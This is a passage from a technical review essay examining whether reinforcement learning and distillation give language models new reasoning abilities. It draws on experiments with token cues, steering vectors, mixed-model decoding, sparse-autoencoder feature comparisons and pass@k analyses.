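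"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data. To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues edited the data and repeated mid-training from the same checkpoint with the same document order. They used 10 billion tokens instead of the original 100 billion, so accuracy was lower throughout. In one version, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken".

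After training on the unedited data, the model solved 2.4% of MATH500 problems when its responses were forced to begin with a blank line and "Chicken". On one problem, it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited data, it solved 37.2% with the same forced opening. "Chicken" still referred to a bird or a food in other contexts.

"Okay" also kept its effect in the model trained on the edited data, giving 38.3% accuracy, although that model almost never wrote the word unprompted. The word had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so some of the association must have formed before the model saw the traces. To remove the effect, the researchers used "Okay," as the label for questions in short question-and-answer documents.

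They then tried the same with an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in another copy of the data. Accuracy with "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt rose from 6% to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". A cue or instruction works if it came before reasoning often enough in the training data, even if it doesn't describe reasoning.

The cue works for OLMo-3 largely because developers added reasoning traces to its training data before releasing the base model. Wang and colleagues note that the effects they report may be especially strong in such models. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. With OLMo-3's prompt, Llama solved 0.5% of MATH500 problems without a cue and at most 2.0% with one. With worked examples in the prompt, it solved 18.7% without a cue, and every cue they tried lowered the score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes out solutions without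 a cue, and adding one raised its score by only two or three points.

### One vector, trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a token cue, which acts once, a steering vector acts at every token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vector at one layer, starting from zeros, with a reward for correct answers and every other weight frozen. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned and therefore not a base model. The scores are averages over six maths tests.

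| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling at temperature 1 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector (layer 14 in Qwen, layer 9 in Llama) | 40.0% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The trained versions were also sampled at temperature 1. Measured from the first row, one vector recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning in Qwen and 88% in Llama. But always taking the most probable token gave about ten points of that gain without any training. Measured from the second row, the vector recovered 80% of the gain in Qwen and 65% in Llama, where full fine-tuning added less than five points.

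The simplest of these vectors acts at the last layer, so no later layer can process it. In Qwen it raised the average to 29.4%, about half of the gain measured from the first row. It points most strongly towards the token "To", and although the model adds it at every token, it mainly affects the first token of the response. This is because a fixed boost does little for a token that was very unlikely anyway, and "To" often opens a solution but seldom fits in the middle of a sentence.

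Sinii and colleagues tested this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector. Qwen's average rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the preferred token was "Step", and the effect was weaker. The gain from such a token depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added "To" to their own prompt for the same Qwen model, its MATH500 score rose by 2.4 points, from 63.3%. Their score without "To" was already higher than the 60.9% that Sinii and colleagues measured with the last-layer vector.

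Vectors at middle layers did much better than the last-layer vector, so they must do more than choose the first token. How they work is unclear. Later layers can make the same vector have different effects at different tokens. For example, a vector at the second-to-last layer made Qwen more likely to write "calculations" where it would have written "solution". The researchers suggest this may discourage it from ending too early. They measured accuracy but did not count instances of verification or backtracking.

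They also trained vectors for every layer of the Llama-3.1-8B base model. When they added these vectors to the Instruct version, they got 74% of the gain that the Instruct model's own vectors gave. Ward and colleagues' averaged vector had not made the Llama base model write "wait", but the base model's accuracy, at least, does seem to respond to vectors trained on it with reinforcement learning.

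### Four tests on competition problems

Results on MATH500 and GSM8K don't show what happens when a problem needs several good decisions in a row. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by zero-RL. They tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%, and they measured how much of that gain they could recover by changing the base model in various ways.

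| Change to the base model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fixed to "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| The RL model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48% | None |

They first tried power sampling, which needs no trained model. It raises the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescales, so likely responses become even more likely. Two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up with about 0.84 and 0.16. On MATH500 this recovered 18% of the gain. On AIME 2024 it did no better than ordinary sampling, and on AIME 2025 it scored 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for always taking the most probable token. Making the base model's likely responses more likely therefore does not explain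 the gain on hard problems. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer, so part of the failure may be due to the method and the limit of 8,192 tokens.

In the second test, both models predicted each next token from the text so far. When their most probable tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. When they differed, the researchers inserted the RL model's choice. They did this at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per response, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain on MATH500 for three pairs of models. The mixture is bound to resemble the RL model to some degree because it uses that model's choice wherever the two differ, so the informative result is how rarely they differed.

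Two other studies also found that the models differ at only a small share of tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning changed the preferred token at 1.0 to 4.1% of positions. The newly preferred token was, on average, about the base model's second choice, and the base model was far less certain at these positions than elsewhere. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that planning words make up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of those where the models disagree most.

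The third test measured how much of the gain came from the opening and how much from the rest. All 1,920 mixed responses began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues forced that word on the base model and gave it no further help. This recovered 35% of the gain. The result is somewhat uncertain, since adding one more word ("Alright, I") lowered accuracy to 11.61%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The RL model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's top choice at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's choice of word and not from reducing randomness.

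Wang and colleagues found that the opening mattered much more than this, and the prompts may explain some of the difference. With Zhang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% on MATH500 with no cue. With Wang and colleagues' prompt it scored 54.9%, and the best cue raised it to 71.5%. The better prompt apparently provided most of the benefit a cue could give. The training differed too. Wang and colleagues' RL version of this model reached 75.4%, not far above the cued base model, while Zhang and colleagues' version reached 84.4%. Reinforcement learning may first teach a model to begin well and only later improve its decisions along the way, but neither study tracked the two separately during training on AIME-level problems.

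### Can a rule supply the later decisions?

The RL model wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so the fourth test added reflective words to the base model's text by rule. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to write a section heading straight after a formula, where the RL model often paused, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Another forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

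Zhang and colleagues also examined 38 successful mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, while openings, pauses and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6%. Many of the ordinary changes probably made no difference to the answer, but the study doesn't show which ones affected it.

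One problem shows how a pause at the right point can lead to a correct answer. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model never answered correctly in 16 attempts, and two of its answers were 118, the sum of the two families. A mixed response also reached 118, and the base model would have gone on to a new heading, but the RL model supplied "Wait" instead. The response, still mostly written by the base model, then checked whether the families overlap, found that both include (0, 0), and answered 117. The mixture solved this problem in 10 of 16 attempts.

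On another problem, about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the pause was also well placed but didn't help. The response had assumed that the diagonals lie along the axes. After a borrowed "Wait", it correctly questioned this assumption but then kept it and gave a wrong answer. The RL model also failed all 16 attempts at this problem.

### What "when, not how" could mean

Venhoff and colleagues say that base models know how to reason and thinking models learn when. The token cues don't fit that description well, because a fixed opening contains no information about where in a solution to check a result. If such an opening is enough to make a base model reason like its trained version, then the base model already has both the steps and a workable sense of when to take them, but lacks a tendency to start writing that kind of solution. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what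 a model can do from what it is likely to do.

Their test of the cue's position supports this reading. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of OLMo-3's responses raised accuracy from 38% to around 70%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. If the word signalled "now is the time to think", it should also help later on, at least sometimes. It seems instead to determine what kind of text the response will be, which it can't do once the response is under way.

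A constant vector is a less clear case. It contains no schedule either, but its effect varies from token to token because the base model's activations do, so any timing it produces must come from the base model. Reinforcement learning may have found a direction that makes the model respond more strongly to distinctions it was already making, or it may just have shifted the model into a better mode, as "To" does.

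The AIME results are different, because what the RL model supplied there depended on the problem and on everything written so far, so a fixed rule could not replace its judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes the prediction most at positions where the base model is uncertain. Given one position from the tenth where the prediction changed most and one from the rest, picking the one where the base model's entropy is higher would be right about 95% of the time. The base model's predictions therefore already show where the decisions are, and on these problems reinforcement learning mostly changed which way the model decided, rather than when.

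How strong the claim is also depends on the size of a step. Every solution is a sequence of tokens, and a base model can write any token in its vocabulary. If each token counts as a step, then all training only teaches a model when to use steps it already had, and the claim is true even of learning to write proofs or sonnets. The claim is substantial only if the steps are larger units that a model might be unable to perform, such as carrying out a check or setting a subgoal.

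Even with larger units, one can object that choosing the next step is most of the skill of reasoning. A chess beginner can learn every legal move in an afternoon but still can't play well, because that requires choosing the right move at the right moment. If reasoning is similar, a base model that can perform every step but solves 10% of AIME problems doesn't know how to reason well.

Experiments can still separate having a skill from recognising when to use it. Suppose a chess coach says only "look at your knight" to a beginner. If the beginner then finds the winning fork, they had only failed to notice it. If they still see nothing, they also lack some chess knowledge. Qu's string puzzles isolate one half of this distinction, because some models could perform each operation but not combine them. The pair-counting problem seems to match the first case, since the base model could do the overlap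 check but had not done it on its own. The rhombus problem seems closer to the second, since the model raised the right doubt but did nothing useful with it.

I think the reply succeeds, but making it means conceding a good deal. Even if a base model can carry out a step when something points to it, the pointing may still be a major part of the job. On AIME, the choices after the opening contributed more to the gain than the opening did, and none of the simple substitutes for those later choices worked. Selecting a step can also take mathematical knowledge as well as a sense of timing. To pick the overlap check over a new heading, a model has to register in some form that two families of solutions might share a member.

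The mixed responses don't show how much of the later gain comes from selection in the narrow sense, because the RL model supplies about 250 words per response, including numbers. It sometimes corrected a value itself, which goes beyond pointing to the step that was needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner test. It would keep only the reflective words that the RL model inserts, in the places where it inserts them, and let the base model write everything else. The result would be compared with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. If the base model then recovered most of the gain, it would be fair to say that it had lacked a sense of when to reflect.

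## Do new internal features appear during reasoning training?

The experiments in the previous section compare what a model writes before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can also compare the internal features of the two versions. If reasoning training only teaches a model when to use steps it already had, the base model should have the features that the trained model relies on. If training adds new steps, the base model may lack some of those features.

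### What would count as a new feature

In this research, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break or the start of a new step. Training could create a direction that the base model never used, which is the only case that strictly counts as a new feature. It could also connect an existing direction to a new behaviour, as fine-tuning seems to have done with the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, or make an existing feature active more often.

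Most researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that Venhoff and colleagues used to sort sentences. To compare versions of a model, they fit one dictionary, freeze it and use it to describe every version. Separate dictionaries can't be compared directly because their entries are numbered arbitrarily, so entry 500 in one doesn't correspond to entry 500 in another.

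The features a dictionary can show depend on the activations used to fit it. Suppose each activation had three numbers and the base model varied only the first two. A dictionary fitted to the base model would have entries along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) but none along the third axis. If the trained model then produced the activation (2, 0, 3), the dictionary would describe it as twice the first entry, and the 3 would appear only in the reconstruction error. Someone who looked only at the entries would conclude that training had added nothing.

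| Dictionary fitted to | Direction used only after training | Direction used only before training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Missed | Found |
| Trained model | Found | Missed |
| Both, pooled | Found if common enough | Found if common enough |

To show that a feature is new, researchers have to find it in the trained model and show that the base model doesn't use it. The second step requires suitable text. If they test only on text the base model wrote, and that model rarely writes checks, a feature that responds to checking a result will look absent, even if the feature would respond to a check written by someone else.

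### Formatting changes first

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, fitted a dictionary to pooled activations from before and during reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had instruction tuning, and trained it with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward required a correct number inside answer tags or a box. The dictionary had 12,288 entries, with 32 active at a time, and covered layer 27 of 28. For each feature $f$, the researchers measured the change in its average activation $\bar{a}_f$ between the start and the final step $T$:

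$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

The change was gradual and mostly confined to about ten features. The features that strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened respond to connecting prose and to the people, objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

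To see whether these features cause the improvement, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened ones to the original model's activations. They scored each answer both with and without the format requirement:

| Version | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before reinforcement learning, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
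| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The first 600 training steps more than tripled the score that the reward measures, but correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points. The confidence intervals fit a test of about 120 problems, so the rise amounts to about four more correct answers. Steering reproduced the gain in formatting, which the abstract describes as recovering around 80% of the performance gain. Most of that gain came from putting answers in tags, so recovering it is weak evidence about reasoning.

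The further 2,000 steps, at a constant learning rate, raised accuracy by about 11 points when correct answers were counted in any format. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. If the test again had 120 problems, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In a separate evaluation, adding worked examples to the prompt gave the untrained model nearly all of the gain that reinforcement learning produced on grade-school problems, but only about a third of the gain on competition problems. On GSM8K, the grade-school test, the examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning without examples. On MATH500, the competition test, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

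Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already solve problems that it first got right after training. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after reinforcement learning, but that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. On average, 23.5% of the samples were correct, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 samples (pass@16) was 91%. All 29 problems had at least one correct answer among the 64.

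So on these problems, reinforcement learning raised the probability of answers the base model could already produce. But even with no exceptions in 29 cases, the true share of unreachable problems could be as high as about 10%. GSM8K is also easy, and a model with 64 tries may reach some whole-number answers by faulty reasoning. The test can't show whether new features formed, because it examines only outputs and uses a different model from the one in the feature analysis.

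Both the original and trained models had a group of features linked to arithmetic, but these features stayed active throughout the solution in the trained model and faded in the original. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500, while removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain from training.

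This comparison could easily have missed a new feature. The researchers measured drift using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they could not have detected a feature for noticing an error in the sixth step. The dictionary also left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. The abstract describes a synthetic benchmark with known features for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but the paper reports no results from it.

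The features a researcher finds also depend on the type of autoencoder. Du and colleagues fitted several types to the same activations, and the most strengthened directions in the sparse types had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 to one another. This is well above the 0.05 expected for random directions, but too low for the autoencoders to have found the same set of features.

### Thirteen features that seem to emerge

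*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the most direct claim that reinforcement learning creates features. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depend on an answer that a program can check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on MATH problems for 58 steps. They then fitted a dictionary of 24,576 entries to layer 16 of the final model, using a temporal sparse autoencoder, which encourages some entries to stay similar from one token to the next. Because they fitted the dictionary to the final model rather than the base model, it could contain features that the base model lacked.

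They then used the frozen dictionary on 29 checkpoints and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^-}$$

Here $\mu_i^+$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on a list of reasoning words, and $\mu_i^-$ is its average on all other words. $H_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how evenly the feature responds to different groups of reasoning words, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how much that evenness counts.

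According to the researchers, most of the features that reinforcement learning strengthened already existed in the base model. But 13 scored near zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end, and the researchers conclude that training built these "from scratch". One responds to the phrase that introduces the final answer, another to openings such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write", and a fourth to words that introduce an action, such as "test" and "using".

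A feature can be active and still score near zero, because the score is a difference. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2% of all activation on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words, and the evenness factor is 0.5. Its score is 0.2% × 0.5 − 0.1% = 0. If training doubles its share on reasoning words, its score rises to 0.1% and it appears to emerge. The researchers argue that none of the 13 features was appreciably active early on, but they plot scores, not activations.

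The curves also begin at step 2, so they leave out the one measurement that would settle the question, which is the one before training. This matters less than the score, because two updates probably changed the model little. The features were also probably already in the base model, because they respond to the introduction of final answers. That model scored 65.0% on MATH500, so it must already have been introducing final answers in a form the grader could read.

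The researchers then compared training on problems of different difficulty. Easy problems were those that the base model solved in all eight attempts, hard problems those that it never solved in eight, and medium problems the rest. They counted features whose scores rose strongly under one kind of training and not under the others:

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average score on five maths tests |
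|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 30.9% |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on hard problems produced the most new features but almost no improvement in the model, which suggests that these features are not new reasoning abilities. A few of the 35 promote words of deduction such as "implies" and "assume", but the researchers consider most of the others "most likely statistical artifacts". Their criterion also required a feature to be among the 0.5% whose scores rose most. In a dictionary of this size, about 123 features meet that condition whatever the training did.

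To test whether the reasoning features matter, the researchers used them to guide reinforcement learning, giving more weight to parts of a response that were followed by larger changes in these features. The average score was 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full data. About three quarters of that difference comes from two additional correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so the result is weak evidence that the features matter.

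### Old concepts, new moves

It is hard to list in advance the concepts a model ought to have for mathematics. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, avoided this problem by using tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions, and a program can work out the best move in each. They used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2, to choose a legal move or the best move. After training, the models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting. The untrained models did so in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the researchers forced them to use the same answer format, so formatting can't explain this gain.

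Nagar and Tan trained classifiers to read concepts directly from the activations, without a dictionary. They scored them by AUC, the probability of ranking a position that has a property above one that lacks it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before reasoning training, classifiers on a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could already tell perfectly whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal. Over reasoning training, AUC went from 0.861 to 0.856 for the strategic situation, such as having to block a win, and from 0.686 to 0.684 for the board's symmetry group.

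The arrangement of the activations did change. The researchers fitted an autoencoder to general text, ran the game positions through it and compressed the result to two dimensions. They then used an F-statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, to measure how clearly each concept separated the positions along the main axis. At layer 12, the F-statistic fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it was and rose from 274 to 2,330 for game progress. It rose only from 82 to 194 for the strategic situation. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning changes which concepts dominate the activations without adding or removing any.

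The most visible change, the rearrangement around layer 12, came well before the layer where the model made its choice. The researchers took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board and replaced its activation at the answer position with the one from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 when nothing was replaced and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the rearrangement may have little to do with why the model plays better.

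After training, the models often found the best move, which they had almost never done before. If the concepts were already in the activations, training most likely changed how the model turns them into a move. This resembles the case of Llama's backtracking direction. An experiment with impossible boards also shows that a model can represent something without acting on it. The trained model's activations separated these boards perfectly from legal ones, but the model still proposed ordinary moves for them.

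The title suggests that the models exploit patterns instead of reasoning, which is harder to assess. The model chose equivalent moves on mirrored and rotated boards only about 57% of the time, so it had not learned that these boards are the same. But the researchers tested seven concepts that they had chosen or found. They also read activations at the last token of the prompt, so the classifiers could not have detected a threat that the model worked out while writing its reasoning.

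### Isolating the difference

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained a small component to capture only the difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A dictionary, by contrast, describes everything in a model's activations, most of which training does not change.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. At every layer, Hu and colleagues put the base model's MLP back into the distilled model and trained an adapter $T$ to make up for the change:

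$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

The adapter had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, and training pushed most of them to be inactive at any given token. The researchers trained it on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from QwQ-32B.

With the base model's MLPs and no adapter, the distilled model wrote short responses and scored much like the base model. Its most probable next token differed from the original distilled model's at 28.5% of positions. With the adapter, this fell to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The model again wrote thousands of tokens per problem and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy from distillation. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly left a similar shortfall, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from training on QwQ's transcripts instead of R1's.

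Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the features based on the text that activates them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 8.6% were directly related to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. But a count of features doesn't measure their effect, and the examples all came from reasoning transcripts, where technical content is common.

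A small share of the features strongly affects how often the model writes "wait". The researchers selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and another 811 that respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt, which together make up 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Adding only these features to the model with the base MLPs raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens.

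Hu and colleagues traced what triggered the word "Wait" in one case, an AIME problem about number bases. The model had correctly concluded that the sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The features that promoted the word depended on the formatting features and on information from the base model's own processing. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no features that represented doubt or checked the answer. Other cases looked similar. In this model, hesitation seems to be more a habit triggered by the prompt format than a response to an error.

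Every adapter feature is new in one sense, because it captures a computation that the base model's MLPs don't perform. But as Hu and colleagues note, the text that activates a feature doesn't show whether the representation behind it is new. Features that promote "wait" take much of their input from the base model, consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning reuses existing directions. The adapter covers only the MLPs, so it can't show what distillation changed in attention.

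### Which attention heads carry the task

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared attention directly. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which draw information from earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers were studying forgetting rather than reasoning, and wanted to know why reinforcement learning damages a model's older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, either with supervised fine-tuning alone or with supervised fine-tuning followed by a variant of GRPO.

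For each version, they searched for the heads that carry the task. They ran the model on a question and on an altered version of it, for example with the answer options swapped, and blended the output of each head $h$:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

Training adjusted the weights $m_h$ to make the model give the altered question's answer while changing as few heads as possible. The researchers call the heads with high weights a circuit. In the original model, the circuit contained 297 of 576 heads.

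| Version | Heads in circuit | Share of the original circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is my calculation. The original circuit includes half of all the heads, so a random set of 296 heads would include about 51% of it. Reinforcement learning kept 17 percentage points more than chance, and supervised fine-tuning only 6. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how much two searches on the same model would overlap, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is noise.

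The contrast is in the same direction as the one Venhoff and colleagues drew between reinforcement learning and distillation. But the supervised fine-tuning here used science answers, not reasoning traces, and the model was already instruction-tuned. The order of training also complicates the comparison, because if reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, it must have brought back heads that fine-tuning had dropped from the circuit.

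Even after reinforcement learning, about 94 of the 296 heads in the circuit, nearly a third, were not in the original circuit. Both versions of the model have the same 576 heads, so training did not add any. At most, it gave some existing heads a new role in answering these questions, and those heads may have done similar work before without the search selecting them.

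## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to solve what its base never could?

To test whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model couldn't, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. This is more direct than comparing internal features, which doesn't answer the question. If the base model solves a problem even once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing solution more likely.

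### What many attempts can show

If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k over $n$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right).$$

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model solves eight of them 10% of the time each and never solves the other two. After reinforcement learning, the model solves five of the ten 90% of the time each and never solves the rest.

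| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 80% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is more than five times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each has ten attempts. If the five problems the trained model solves are among the eight the base model solves, training has made some solutions reliable and lost others, without adding any new ones.

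In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. According to the summary in Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base model had the higher pass@k once k reached the hundreds. The base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. With up to 1,024 attempts, there were only 0 to 1% of problems on AIME 2024 and MATH500 that the trained model solved but its base did not.

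One explanation for the lost problems, which Yang credits to later work, is that small groups of responses often miss rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a GRPO group of 16 responses contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. Groups without a correct response provide no signal about accuracy on that problem, while updates from easier problems keep changing the model and may make the rare solution even rarer.

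Pass@k is hard to interpret when k is large, because a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but someone still has to read the reasoning behind a success that occurs once in hundreds of attempts. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or a workable method that doesn't fit within the token limit.

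### Finishing, reliability and reach

A response that hits the token limit scores zero, even if it was close to an answer. Yang therefore examined how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from finishing within the limit, comparing each of 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the model its developers started from. Those starting models were already thinking models, many of them distilled from R1, so the results are only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model.

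Yang sampled eight answers per problem from each model at several token limits. MATH500 and 276 recent competition problems tested mathematics, the subject the developers had trained on. A set of 300 problems and a harder set of 671 tested physics, which was mostly absent from the training.

If $f$ is the share of answers that a model finishes and $r$ is the share of finished answers that are correct, its accuracy is $f \times r$. The change from the starting model (0) to the trained one (RL) then splits into two parts:

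$$\Delta = \underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}} - f_0)\,r_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_0\,(r_{\text{RL}} - r_0)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for an accuracy of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5 points come from finishing more answers, and 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points come from getting more of the finished answers right.

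Yang then separates out a third part, called reach. It is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction corrects for luck, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics answers, and finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score across physics and MATH500. Much of the gap between the starting and trained models closed when the starting models had a higher token limit. Yang selected problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On fresh samples at that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models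 scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the limit developers had used in training. On average, greater reliability added 3.2 points to these models' physics scores, and finishing more answers added 0.2. To explain the reliability gain, Yang took 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model then compared correct and incorrect solutions. In 12 cases, they differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker graded it. The language model identified a decisive step in 26 of the other 28, and all 26 steps also appeared in the starting model's own samples. In 17 of the 26, the starting model's wrong solutions stated the step but did not carry it through.

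That last result doesn't fit the idea that reasoning training teaches a model when to use its steps. In those 17 cases, the starting model had already chosen the right step but failed to execute it, so training improved how well the model carried out the step.

Reach was small everywhere. It averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets. Yang also followed up 121 physics problems that, at 16,000 tokens, only the trained model had solved:

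| What the follow-up found | Problems |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
| On fresh samples, it was no longer a problem that only the trained model solved | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The trained model really did solve something the starting model didn't | 3 |

Reading 23 more cases turned up two more real wins, for a total of 5 in 144.

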